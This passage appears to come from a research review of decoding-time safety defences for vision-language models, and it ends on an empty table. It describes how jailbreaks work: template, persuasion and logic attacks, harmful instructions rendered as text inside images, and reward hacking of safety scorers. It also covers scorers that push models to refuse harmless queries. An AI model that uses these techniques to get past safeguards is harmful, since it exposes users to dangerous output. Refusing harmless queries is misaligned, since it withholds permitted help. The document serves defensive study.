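GuardAlign looks for danger in parts of the picture. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAlign*, point out that one similarity score for a whole image can miss a small dangerous object in a busy scene. Their method cuts the image into patches and uses CLIP to compare each patch with several wordings of each unsafe category. It combines the comparisons with optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Here one distribution covers the patches and the other covers the wordings. If T(m, n) is the amount moved from patch m to wording n, the method chooses T to minimise

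sum over m and n of T(m, n) · [1 − similarity(m, n)]

The cost of moving weight between a patch and a wording is low when the two match well. GuardAlign blacks out the patches with a low cost and gives the model the masked image. It also puts a safety reminder before the request and increases the attention to it in the model's middle layers. GuardAlign is an alternative to steering because it doesn't score the answer during decoding.

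Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods on SPA-VL Harm. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses for five of the seven models they tested.

| Model | No defence | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.04 | 16.98 | 10.31 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.75 | 15.09 | 11.36 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.55 | 13.96 | 8.26 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 15.85 | 6.79 | 5.21 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 7.17 | 2.64 | 1.25 |

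GuardAlign was also much faster than ETA on these harmful prompts. The test took LLaVA-1.5-7B 37 minutes without a defence, 42 minutes with GuardAlign and two and a half hours with ETA. ETA slows the model mainly on inputs that trigger the search. On two benchmarks of ordinary questions, it added only 0.05 and 0.14 seconds per answer.

Strengthening attention to the reminder without masking reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate only to 32.12%, so masking parts of the image probably accounts for much of GuardAlign's advantage. With GuardAlign, accuracy on VQAv2, a test of ordinary questions about pictures, rose slightly from 78.51% to 79.21%, even though masking could remove details that a harmless question depends on. GuardAlign still depends on a list of things that look unsafe, so it cannot detect when an ordinary object is dangerous because of what the user plans to do with it.

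### Reading the base model's own state

The base model processes the image before it starts to answer, so its hidden states contain information about the image that a text-only scorer lacks. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) computes its safety score from these hidden states. It reduces the last layer's hidden state to four numbers and fits a logistic regression that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Fitting this probe takes about two minutes.

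At each of the first few steps, the decoder takes the k most probable tokens and runs the base model one step further on each. The probe scores the resulting hidden states, and the decoder draws the next token using these scores:

q(t) = exp(score(t)) / sum of exp(score) over the k tokens

This is the steering formula without p(t). Once a token is on the shortlist, its original probability no longer matters, so a token with a 1% probability has no disadvantage against one with 90%. Only the shortlist keeps the text fluent, and small values of k worked best.

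The probe learned to recognise harmful prompts, not harmful answers. It still works during decoding because, as Zeng and colleagues found, when the prompt is harmful, the probe's score in the first few tokens is higher if the model is refusing than if it is complying. Drawing tokens by score therefore favours refusals. The difference fades later in the answer, and applying the probe for more steps did not make the model much safer.

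Harmful requests are harder to detect when they are conveyed by an image, because their hidden states lie closer to those of harmless requests than typed ones do. SafeSteer therefore estimates the average difference between image-based and typed harmful requests and uses it to shift the hidden state before the first token, much as Liu and colleagues did with blank images. The formula as printed would move the state away from typed requests instead of towards them, which is probably a sign error. SafeSteer also makes this correction only when it has classified the prompt as harmful, so it doesn't correct the harmful image prompts it fails to detect.

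SafeSteer's effect varied widely by model. On MM-SafetyBench, which conveys harmful requests partly through pictures, the attack success rate fell from 15.13% to 1.75% for Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 37.62% to 30.37% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The probe can choose a refusal only if the base model puts one on the shortlist, and a model with weak safety training may not. For Qwen2.5-VL, the probe or the correction alone achieved most of the reduction, with rates of 2.50% and 2.65% respectively.

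SafeSteer barely slowed Qwen2.5-VL, which produced 93 tokens per second with it and 98 without. The model also refused fewer harmless requests with SafeSteer, 15.41% instead of 21.33%. Its score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, fell from 57.5 to 52.2, while Qwen3-VL's rose from 46.6 to 56.0. These scores should be read with some caution because Zeng and colleagues also took their 200 examples of harmless prompts from MM-Vet.

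### Reward models that take the image

The most direct solution is a reward model that takes the image, the request and the answer as input. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues built one at Meta and the Mila institute for *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025). It scores visual accuracy, not safety, but their results show that such a model can steer decoding.

The first scorer is PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, with an added layer that outputs one number. It was trained on pairs of responses to the same image, one of which described things that were not there. Two terms added to the Bradley–Terry loss pulled the accurate response's score towards 1 and the inaccurate one's towards 0. The second scorer measures completeness. An object detector lists the objects in the image, and the score is the share of them that the caption mentions. After each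 sentence, the decoder weights the two scores by w and 1 − w and keeps the best of up to 30 candidates.

| Decoding of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Mentioned objects that are not in the picture | Objects in the picture that the caption mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 15.05% | 81.30% |
| Accuracy score only (w = 1) | 4.53% | 76.04% |
| Equal weights (w = 0.5) | 5.34% | 78.63% |
| Completeness score only (w = 0) | 24.20% | 85.23% |

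An earlier method that steered with CLIP reached only 9.48% in the first column. The purpose-built scorer did better than CLIP, which was not trained to detect false descriptions. This suggests that safety methods relying on CLIP could also gain from a dedicated model. The same scorer improved Llama-3.2-Vision and SmolVLM-2 without retraining. The main drawback was speed, as a caption took 14.8 seconds with 30 candidates and 1.4 seconds with greedy search.

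The scorer scored the right response higher in 82.05% of held-out pairs from the datasets it was trained on, but in only 67.68% of pairs from a dataset it had not trained on. Adding 83,000 training pairs made steering worse, raising the share of invented objects at equal weights from 5.34% to 7.83%.

A reward model can also take an image as input and largely ignore it. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that removing the images, in training or in testing, barely reduced multimodal reward models' accuracy on data like their training data. The models had learned shortcuts from the text and did poorly on new data where those shortcuts didn't work. A safety scorer could fail the same way, for example by learning that polite refusals are always the safer response.

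Better data can make such shortcuts less useful. *ContraSafe-VL* includes pairs made up of an image and an edited version of it. If the same answer is safe with one image and unsafe with the other, a model has to use the image to score both correctly. *SafeGRPO* (2025) labels 3,000 examples separately for the safety of the image, the text and the two combined, which covers cases where each part is harmless on its own but the combination is not. However, it discards examples whose safety is uncertain, so the training set contains few borderline cases.

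Safety data with labelled answers is still fairly scarce. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier multimodal safety datasets and found that five had no safety labels for responses. BeaverTails-V does have them, for about 30,000 pairs of responses in 20 categories of harm. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) says it has separate safety and helpfulness rankings and a severity label for each image. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) trains reward and cost models on images and text, but uses them to change the model's weights. Its cost model could in principle steer a decoder too, although scoring unfinished answers would be a problem.

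*BaseReward* (2025) found that training on text-only preferences improves multimodal reward models, but that a scorer built from a plain language model is better at judging text-only tasks. It recommends keeping both and choosing between them by input type. To save computation, *You Only Judge Once* (2026) uses a multimodal reward model that scores several responses in a single pass. That would suit a decoder comparing ten candidates, though some of the model's safety training data comes from PKU-SafeRLHF, which has no images.

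### How accurate are safety scorers?

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), an early test, had eight models pick the better of two responses to a prompt with an image. About half of the 1,008 safety pairs concerned social bias. A typical question was whether the person in a photo was rich or poor, and the right answer was "unclear". Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 94.5% of these pairs and LLaVA-1.5-13B on 20.1%, far worse than guessing. In the other half, the question was whether a meme was hateful, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right only 60.6% of the time.

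All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. Neither task requires the models to judge whether an answer would help someone cause harm, which a steering score has to measure. The benchmark also included only models prompted to act as judges, because few trained multimodal reward models were public at the time.

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) has a more relevant test, which measures how well guard classifiers detect harmful responses. It uses the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier both catches most harmful responses and raises few false alarms. Llama Guard 4 scored 60.01 out of 100 on text benchmarks and 42.73 on image benchmarks. So a guard that accepts images can still be considerably worse at judging responses about them than at judging responses to text.

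The largest general-purpose models now do well at moderation without special training. *Omni-UBench* (2026) combines safety, usefulness and reliability in one score. MiMo-V2.5, which has 311 billion parameters, came first with 91.9, while Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 32.3. The smaller model still scored 80.3 for safety alone, but partly by flagging many harmless queries as harmful. Steering with such a scorer would push the base model towards refusing harmless queries too.

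This is awkward for steering, which favours small scorers. Specialised training may close some of the gap. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter guard on 1.5 million examples, and its F1 score was about 4% higher than the previous best. The guard scores an answer together with its image and request on a continuous scale of risk. A decoder can use such a score to rank two answers even when a binary classifier would label both unsafe.

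The same project showed how uncertain the labels are. Wang and colleagues had three existing guards, one of them text-only, rate the same requests and responses, and the ratings often differed. They used these ratings to sort the examples into five levels of risk, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe. When people compared pairs of examples from neighbouring levels, they judged the higher-labelled example riskier 61.8% of the time and called 22.4% of pairs a tie. For pairs at least two levels apart, they agreed with the labels 80.2% of the time. So some of a scorer's apparent error on borderline cases reflects real disagreement about what is safe.

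### Pushing too hard on an imperfect score

A scorer that is right on average can still steer a decoder towards poor responses, because the decoder favours high scores and the scorer overrates some responses. With more candidates or a larger λ, the decoder selects more of these overrated responses. The result is reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls.

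A simple example shows how quickly this can happen. Rank every response that the base model might write by its score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Suppose a response's true safety equals its rank u, except that the top 5% are unsafe texts that fool the scorer and have a true safety of 0. The top rank among N random responses has density N · u^(N−1), so the average true safety of best-of-N is the integral of u · N · u^(N−1) from 0 to 0.95, which equals

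N/(N + 1) · 0.95^(N+1)

This is 0.45 for a single response and rises to 0.62 for N = 4. It then falls to 0.52 for N = 10 and 0.07 for N = 50, because 50 samples almost always include at least one of the misleading texts.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that true quality under best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. The paper describes reward hacking as inevitable, but its theorem also allows quality to keep rising. Whether quality eventually falls depends on the scorer's errors at its highest scores.

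They tested this with a scorer whose errors they could measure. They used AlpacaRM, an established reward model, as the measure of true quality. They then trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, to imitate its preferences, and reversed some of the labels to simulate disagreement between people. Each small model chose among up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, AlpacaRM's score for the chosen response rose at first and then fell as the number of candidates grew. The prompts were general instructions, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how soon it would happen with a safety scorer.

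When Mañas and colleagues steered image captioning for completeness alone, the captions mentioned more of the objects in the picture, as intended. The share of invented objects also rose, from 15.05% to 24.20%, because the score had no penalty for them. A text-only safety score has a similar omission. It rewards answers that sound safe, and a vague warning can sound safe without mentioning the actual danger in the picture.

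One remedy is to select less aggressively. Soft best-of-N draws one of the N responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score), so a single overrated response does not always win. The right λ follows from the steering formula. If S is true safety and V is the score, increasing λ slightly changes a response's probability q at the rate q · (V − average V). The average true safety therefore changes at the rate

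average of S · (V − average V) under q = covariance of S and V under q

Stronger steering improves safety as long as the higher-scoring responses from the steered model still tend to be safer. If the score is perfect, S equals V, so their covariance is never negative and stronger steering never reduces safety. If the score is imperfect, the best λ is where the covariance of S and V reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure finds the best λ, or the best N, from a sample of responses with known values of both S and V. In a controlled test where the scorer was wrong only about its top 5% of responses, choosing λ this way raised true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

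They also propose drawing the number of candidates at random from a Poisson distribution, which comes very close to the exact solution of the RLHF objective and leaves only one setting to tune. Other researchers have averaged several reward models, so that a bad response has to score well on all of them, or penalised responses that the base model would rarely write. These methods need more computation or extra estimates.

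HedgeTune needs true scores for its sample, which for safety would mean human labels or a much stronger judge. It also sets λ for the kinds of prompt in that sample. A jailbreak can produce responses unlike any in the sample, and the scorer may overrate those responses far more often than the sampled ones.

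## Does steering stop known jailbreaks of multimodal models?

Steering with a safety reward model stops most of the known jailbreaks that researchers have tried against it. The main evidence comes from Immune, a method by Ghosal and colleagues. It cut the average attack success rate across multimodal models from 52.56% to 11.51%, while a score for general ability barely changed. The attacks came from fixed public collections, and nobody adapted them to the defence. The benefit varied a lot with the model and the type of attack.

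### How Immune chooses a token

Immune applies the token-level steering formula to a shortlist of tokens, much as ARGS does. At each step, the base model proposes ten tokens, a safety reward model scores each one, and the decoder chooses among them using the reweighted probabilities.

Ghosal and colleagues tried different shortlist lengths and values of λ on LLaVA-1.5. They measured attack success and the score on MM-Vet, the test of general ability, and found that a shortlist of ten candidates and λ = 1 worked best.

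The best λ for one reward model may be quite wrong for another, because ordinary reward models have no fixed scale. In the earlier example with three openings, scores ran from 0 to 1, and λ = 1 had little effect. If a reward model instead scores refusing 4.25 points above complying, λ = 1 multiplies the odds of refusing by about 70, as λ = 5 did in that example.

### The attacks

The largest collection, JailBreakV-28K, consists mostly of text jailbreaks with a picture attached. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailBreakV*, started from 2,000 harmful requests covering 16 safety policies. They generated 89,940 jailbreak prompts against eight text-only language models and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models. They then paired each prompt with four pictures: a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph and a generated picture related to the request. That makes 20,000 text-based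 attacks, in three families:

- Template attacks leave the harmful request as it is and surround it with other text.
- Persuasion attacks rephrase the request as an argument for answering it.
- Logic attacks disguise the request or approach it indirectly.

The choice of image made little difference to the text-based attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which succeeded 59.9% of the time with a blank image, 62.1% with noise, 60.3% with a photograph and 63.2% with a generated image. The same prompts succeeded 92.7% of the time with no image against Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, partly because Luo and colleagues had selected prompts that worked on similar models. These attacks defeat the language model's safety training and do not depend on the modality gap. They are also a favourable test for steering because even a text-only scorer receives the whole attack.

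The other 8,000 attacks in JailBreakV-28K put harmful content into the image. Some of them use FigStep, which presents a harmful instruction as a picture of text alongside a neutral typed prompt. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) reports an average success rate of 82.50% on six open models, using harmful questions on ten topics. Luo and colleagues measured 4.9% to 21.6% on their ten models. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, and Luo and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge, so neither figure is a general success rate for FigStep.

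*MM-SafetyBench* hides only the key phrase of a request in the image. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, from illegal activity to health advice. Each question comes with three images: a generated picture of the key phrase, the phrase as written text, and both together. The typed question refers to the image instead of stating the phrase. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 41.01% of the questions as plain text, 45.37% with the generated picture, 71.52% with the written phrase and 72.14% with both. The written phrase therefore accounted for most of the increase.

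Ghosal and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether an attack had succeeded. Liu and colleagues had also used GPT-4, after three engineers checked answers by hand and found its judgements about as good as their own. That check was of GPT-4 applying MM-SafetyBench's criteria, and the criteria matter a great deal.

### The rival defences

Ghosal and colleagues compared Immune with three other defences that leave the base model's weights unchanged. Two of them only add text to the prompt. The FigStep safety prompt adds a request to check the image for harmful written instructions. AdaShield adds a request to look for harmful text or objects and to answer "I am sorry" if there are any. The third, CoCA, runs the model with and without a written safety principle at each token and amplifies the difference the principle makes.

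The table shows the overall comparison.

| Defence | Average attack success rate | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.56% | 34.07 |
| CoCA | 35.03% | 31.25 |
| AdaShield | 24.63% | 27.25 |
| Immune | 11.51% | 33.75 |

AdaShield stops more than half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but it lowers the MM-Vet score by a fifth. It gives its warning before every question, including harmless ones. Immune has an advantage on harmless questions because all ten candidates should get similar safety scores, which leaves the base model's probabilities nearly unchanged. Its drop of 0.32 points is tiny for a test of 218 questions. However, MM-Vet tests skills such as recognising objects, reading text and doing arithmetic, and is not designed to measure how often a steered model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

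The FigStep safety prompt was a weak baseline, since Gong and colleagues had already found that changing the system prompt was an ineffective defence against FigStep. But prompts can work much better. When Liu and colleagues added a single sentence asking the model to refuse unsafe questions, the attack success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 77.33% to 15.68% on a subset of 168 questions. The same sentence helped other models less, which Liu and colleagues attribute to those models' weaker ability to follow instructions. A steering decoder therefore has to outperform a well-worded prompt, which requires almost no extra resources, as well as an undefended model.

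All of these comparisons come from the team that developed Immune. Independent tests of other defences suggest that results from one setting may not hold in another. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) tested 13 defences, including CoCA, on three models against four types of attack, and found very uneven protection.

### Results on text-based attacks

In the best-known result for Immune, Ghosal and colleagues report that it lowered the success rate of text-based jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.6 by 57.82% compared with no defence and by 16.78% compared with the best existing defence. These figures are almost certainly percentage points, because the paper elsewhere gives the difference between 24.63% and 11.51% as 13.12%. If so, the best existing defence lowered the rate by about 41 points and Immune lowered it by about 17 more, which is still a substantial gain.

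With Qwen-VL, Immune helped most against template attacks, which succeeded most often on the base model. Averaged over the four kinds of picture, their success rate fell from 51.2% to 17.5%, while the rate for logic attacks fell from 10.8% to 5.5% and for persuasion attacks from 4.3% to 2.5%. The safety score in this experiment came from a version of Qwen-VL trained with DPO instead of from a separate reward model.

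Template attacks, which wrap set phrases around a harmful request, also dominate JailBreakV-28K. They make up about 92% of its text-based attacks, as calculated from the success rates that Luo and colleagues give for each family and for all text-based attacks together. An overall average on the benchmark therefore mostly measures resistance to templates, with little weight on persuasion attacks, where a scorer may find the harmful intent harder to recognise.

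The choice of judge seems less of a problem here than it was for FigStep. Luo and colleagues, using Llama Guard as the judge, found that template attacks succeeded 39.6% to 49.0% of the time on Qwen-VL-Chat, depending on the picture. Ghosal and colleagues, using GPT-4 as the judge, found rates of 46.1% to 53.3% on undefended Qwen-VL.

### Results on attacks through the image

Detailed MM-SafetyBench figures are available for seven scenarios: economic harm, political lobbying, privacy violation, legal opinion, financial advice, health consultation and government decisions. Each scenario has three kinds of image, giving 21 attack success rates per model and defence. The table shows the unweighted averages of these rates. Ghosal and colleagues report lower averages, which do not match their individual results. For undefended LLaVA-1.5, they report 9.28% instead of 13.9%.

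| Model | No defence | FigStep safety prompt | AdaShield | CoCA | Immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 4.1% | 13.9% | 1.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 13.9% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 11.9% | 1.7% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 3.4% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 8.2% | 2.6% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 4.2% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Immune has the lowest average on three of the four models. AdaShield is slightly ahead on MiniGPT-4-13B, although the printed averages put Immune ahead there too, with 0.49% against 1.09%. CoCA made three of the four models less safe than no defence, although it reduced attack success in its own paper. The settings used here may not have suited it.

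Immune's clearest success is on privacy violations with the two LLaVA models. When the image contained both the picture and the written phrase, Immune lowered the attack success rate from 62.56% to 12.65% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 44.95% to 8.80% on LLaVA-1.6. AdaShield lowered it to 15.05% and 23.21%, respectively. AdaShield was also erratic. When the image contained only the written phrase, it raised the rate on LLaVA-1.6 from 19.22% to 39.16%, while Immune reduced it to 4.62%.

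Immune did much less for MiniGPT-4, and its worst results were on economic harm with the 13B version. These are the attack success rates for that case:

| Image | No defence | AdaShield | Immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 16.30% | 8.46% | 12.31% |
| Written phrase | 16.19% | 15.86% | 22.13% |
| Both | 24.23% | 12.15% | 20.26% |

AdaShield did better than Immune with all three kinds of image, and with the written phrase Immune did worse than no defence. The scenario has only 122 questions, so the increase from 16.19% to 22.13% is about seven answers and could easily be chance. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss, because Immune barely improved on the undefended model with any kind of image. One possible reason is that MiniGPT-4 seldom puts the start of a refusal among its ten most likely tokens. The safety reward model may also fail to detect economic harm, although it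 did well on the same scenario with LLaVA.

Attack success can also be low because a model is weak rather than safe. Liu and colleagues found that some models gave harmless answers because they misread the text in the image or described the picture instead of following the request. A defence has little room to reduce attack success on such models.

### Scenarios with nothing to defend against

Many of these comparisons could not have shown a benefit because the attacks rarely or never succeeded even without the defense. Of the 84 undefended rates for the four models, 58 were below 5%, including 30 that were zero. Yet several of the same scenarios had the highest attack success rates in the benchmark when Liu and colleagues tested them. The table compares Liu and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with Ghosal and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5, both for attacks that use the picture and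 written phrase together.

| Scenario | No defence, original MM-SafetyBench test | No defence, Immune study | Immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 51.08% | 62.56% | 12.65% |
| Economic harm | 15.57% | 22.11% | 9.44% |
| Political lobbying | 96.73% | 27.59% | 0% |
| Legal opinion | 96.92% | 0.86% | 0% |
| Financial advice | 100.00% | 5.88% | 0% |
| Health consultation | 100.00% | 2.29% | 0% |
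| Government decisions | 99.33% | 4.76% | 0% |

The gap probably comes from different definitions of harm. Model size does not explain it, since LLaVA-1.5-13B scored about the same as the 7B version in the last five scenarios. Liu and colleagues count an answer about law, money or health as unsafe unless it includes a statement that the model is not qualified and a warning about the risk. They count an answer on a political topic as unsafe if it contains an opinion. Ghosal and colleagues used GPT-4 to detect jailbreaks, and a plain answer to a question about taxes would not usually count as one. The two studies' results are roughly similar for privacy and economic harm, the two scenarios where the harm is more obvious.

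The zeros for Immune in the lower rows are therefore weak evidence. They do not show that steering makes a model add the missing warning to its medical advice, because the judge apparently did not check for one. The benchmark in *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping only the eight MM-SafetyBench categories in which the harm is clear. It conveys questions from these categories and from FigStep through realistic scenes.

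The detailed figures also omit some of the most relevant scenarios: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and pornography. *Steering Generative AI on the Fly*, Ghosal's thesis, gives a broader result, a 30% to 60% reduction in attack success across five models and four benchmarks.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ghosal and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an attacker can reduce a steered model's safety. They describe this as "provable guarantees against jailbreaks" on their project page, but in the conference proceedings they claim only "insights" into why the method improves safety, which is a better description.

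The theorem compares two situations. In one, an ideal model answers ordinary prompts. In the other, the steered model answers an attacker's prompts. The shortfall G is the difference in average safety score:

G = average R(ideal model, ordinary prompts) − average R(steered model, attacker's prompts)

R is the number that the safety reward model gives. The attacker starts from the ordinary distribution of prompts, p₀, and shifts it towards prompts with low safety scores:

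p_attack(prompt) = p₀(prompt) · exp(−μ · R(prompt)) / Z

This is the steering formula with a minus sign, and μ measures how hard the attacker pushes. The theorem then gives

G ≤ R_max · √(μ · (R_mean − R_min) / 2) + KL(ideal ‖ base) / λ

Here R_max is the highest possible score, and R_mean and R_min are the average and lowest scores of ordinary prompts. The square root (the attacker term) covers the damage from changing the prompts. The rest (the base-model term) covers the distance between the steered model and the ideal one.

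The proof splits G into these two parts by considering how the ideal model would do on the attacker's prompts. For the attacker term, the average of any score between 0 and R_max can differ between the two prompt distributions by at most R_max times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to at most √(KL/2), and the attacker's formula limits the KL divergence to at most μ · (R_mean − R_min).

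The base-model term follows from the steering objective. The steered model maximises λ times the average score minus its KL divergence from the base model. The ideal model cannot do better on that objective, so

λ · R_ideal − KL(ideal ‖ base) ≤ λ · R_steered − KL(steered ‖ base)

where R_ideal and R_steered are the two models' average scores. Dropping the last KL, which is never negative, and rearranging gives R_ideal − R_steered ≤ KL(ideal ‖ base) / λ.

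The three-opening example shows how loose this bound can be. Suppose the ideal model always refuses, while the base model refuses with probability 0.10. The KL divergence is then log(1/0.10), or 2.30. At λ = 5 the base-model term is 0.46, while the actual shortfall is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. At λ = 1 the term is 2.30, so the bound rules nothing out, because scores only run from 0 to 1.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the base-model term is very small in practice, because most current models have already had safety training. This is doubtful for jailbreak prompts, which work by making safe answers unlikely. If the ideal model never gives an answer that the judge would call harmful, its KL divergence from the base model is at least log(1/s), where s is the share of the base model's answers that are safe. As a rough check, the average attack success rate in their own results is 52.56%, which gives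 an average s of 0.4744 and an average divergence of at least 0.75. For a jailbreak that leaves only one safe answer in a thousand, the divergence is at least 6.9. These numbers matter less if the reward model has a wide range of scores, because the shortfall is then small relative to that range.

The attacker term does not contain λ or anything else about the decoder, so steering cannot reduce it. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.9 for ordinary prompts and a minimum of 0. At μ of about 2.2, the term reaches 1 and no longer limits anything. An attacker of that strength makes the most dangerous prompts only about nine times as common relative to the safest ones, while someone who sends only jailbreaks is a far stronger attacker.

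Ghosal and colleagues reply that an attacker cannot move too far from ordinary prompts, because the prompts would stop making sense. But some jailbreaks work without reading naturally. JailBreakV-28K, for example, includes prompts optimised by computer. Such prompts can still be harmful, though Gong and colleagues note that a filter for improbable text can easily spot them.

The proof also assumes that the decoder finds the exact optimum over whole responses. Immune does not, because it chooses one token at a time from ten candidates. Even if it did, the theorem would limit the loss in the reward model's score, not the harm to people. If the reward model scores a dangerous answer highly, the bound holds and the user still gets that answer.

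## How strongly should the score act, and can its errors be bounded?

A decoder that reweights every token by its safety score also changes answers that were already safe. Suppose three possible openings have base probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and safety values of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.95, so the base model would very likely finish any of them safely. At λ = 5, the steering formula changes the probabilities to about 0.77, 0.14 and 0.09. Average safety rises only from 0.968 to 0.974, but the second opening, which might lead to the most helpful answer, becomes 30% less likely.

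Such shifts add up over an answer. If every token in a 100-token answer shifted this much, the steered decoder would reproduce the unsteered answer less than 0.1% of the time, even with the same random draws. Most real shifts are smaller, because most tokens have little effect on safety. Even so, when Einbinder and colleagues ran ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS, every answer differed from the base model's.

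They call a change to an answer that would have been safe anyway an unnecessary intervention. It can make the answer worse because the safety score ignores style, coherence and most of what makes an answer helpful. Lowering λ reduces the problem but also weakens steering where it is needed. In the earlier example of a harmful request, the model still complied 61% of the time at λ = 1. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for choosing λ, finds the best compromise on average but applies the same λ to every answer.

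### Filtering tokens by value

Value-filtered decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces the constant push with a threshold c. The decoder samples only from tokens whose value is at least c and leaves their relative probabilities alone:

q(t) = p(t) / Z if V(t) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total base probability of the tokens that pass. Of all the distributions that exclude tokens that score below c, this one is closest to the base model, with a KL divergence of log(1/Z).

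With c = 0.3, all three safe openings pass and nothing changes. In the harmful-request example, complying and hedging have values of 0.10 and 0.20, so only the refusal passes. Average safety is then 0.95, compared with 0.85 for reweighting at λ = 5, and the KL divergence is 2.30 instead of 1.64. The filter acts less often than reweighting but moves further from the base model when it does. Acting rarely may be enough even for models that reason at length before answering, since *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) found that steering a few early reasoning steps usually restores safety.

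If the values were exact, filtering with any threshold c above zero would produce only safe answers, provided that some first token passes. A finished answer has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, so the filter would block the last token of every unsafe answer. After the first token, the decoder would always have another that passes. The value of the text so far is an average of the values of the possible next tokens, so if it is at least c, at least one of theirs is too. The unsafe answers that remain in practice must therefore come from errors in the estimated values or from the limited number of tokens the decoder tries.

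### How often does the filter disturb a safe answer?

Let s be the chance that the base model answers a given prompt safely. As the model writes, V moves up and down, and it ends at 1 if the answer is safe. The filter disturbs a safe answer if V falls below c anywhere along the way. Einbinder and colleagues proved a limit on how often this happens, using the quantity

L = (1 − V)/V · s/(1 − s)

Before the first token, V equals s, so L is 1. By Bayes' rule, L is also the probability of the text so far among the model's unsafe answers to the prompt, divided by its probability among the safe ones.

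Among answers that end safely, the average of L after the next token equals its current value. Each possible next token multiplies L by the token's probability among unsafe answers divided by its probability among safe ones. The average weights each result by the token's probability among safe answers, which cancels the denominator. The remaining probabilities add up to 1, leaving the current value of L. A process with this property is called a martingale, and a standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

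A gambler who starts with 1 unit, plays fair games and cannot go into debt has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching a units. This is Ville's inequality. V is below c exactly when L is above (1 − c)/c · s/(1 − s), so for a safe answer

chance that V ever falls below c ≤ c/(1 − c) · (1 − s)/s

For s = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the limit is about 4.8%.

For a mixture of prompts, the theorem replaces (1 − s)/s with its average over the prompts that led to safe answers. Each prompt contributes safe answers in proportion to s, so s cancels and the average equals the overall share of unsafe answers divided by the overall share of safe ones. If 86% of all answers are safe, c = 0.3 disturbs at most 7.0% of them.

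The bound is useless for prompts that the base model usually answers unsafely. At s = 0.1 and c = 0.3 it is 3.9, but any probability is at most 1. Most interventions on such prompts are necessary, so a useful bound matters less there.

### Calibrating a learned score

The proof requires the value before each token to equal the average of the values after it. A trained scorer only approximates this, so its estimates can fall below c through error alone, and the bound no longer holds.

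Einbinder and colleagues repair it with conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a threshold from examples:

1. Collect answers that the base model wrote without steering and that a judge labelled safe.
2. Record the lowest estimated value that each answer reached.
3. Choose an acceptable rate of unnecessary intervention, α, and set c as high as possible while keeping the share of answers that dipped below it within α, after a small correction for sample size.

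With 860 safe answers and α = 5%, c is the 43rd-lowest of the recorded values. A new safe answer from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 861 possible ranks, so it falls below c with probability 43/861, just under 5%.

This works with any scorer, but a poor one gives low values to many safe answers, which forces c down and lets more unsafe text through. The guarantee limits only how often safe answers are disturbed, and it assumes that users' prompts resemble the calibration prompts. A threshold calibrated on general conversation might disturb far more than 5% of safe answers about medicine.

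### What the filter achieved

In the experiments, the decoder drew one token from the base model and accepted it if its estimated value was at least c. Otherwise it drew 39 more and took the first that passed, or the one with the highest value if none did. A small three-layer network estimated these values from the base model's hidden states. Einbinder and colleagues trained it on answers to 5,000 prompts, with 16 or 24 answers per prompt.

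The filter raised the share of harmless answers from 0.84 to 0.935 on HH-RLHF, from 0.76 to 0.935 on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 0.86 to 0.925 on BeaverTails. Controlled decoding with the same scorer reached 0.905, 0.795 and 0.885. But the filter's results used α values of 0.45, 0.85 and 0.65, which allowed it to disturb a large share of the safe answers. The table shows how the HH-RLHF results changed with α.

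| Allowed rate of unnecessary intervention (α) | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Answers left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
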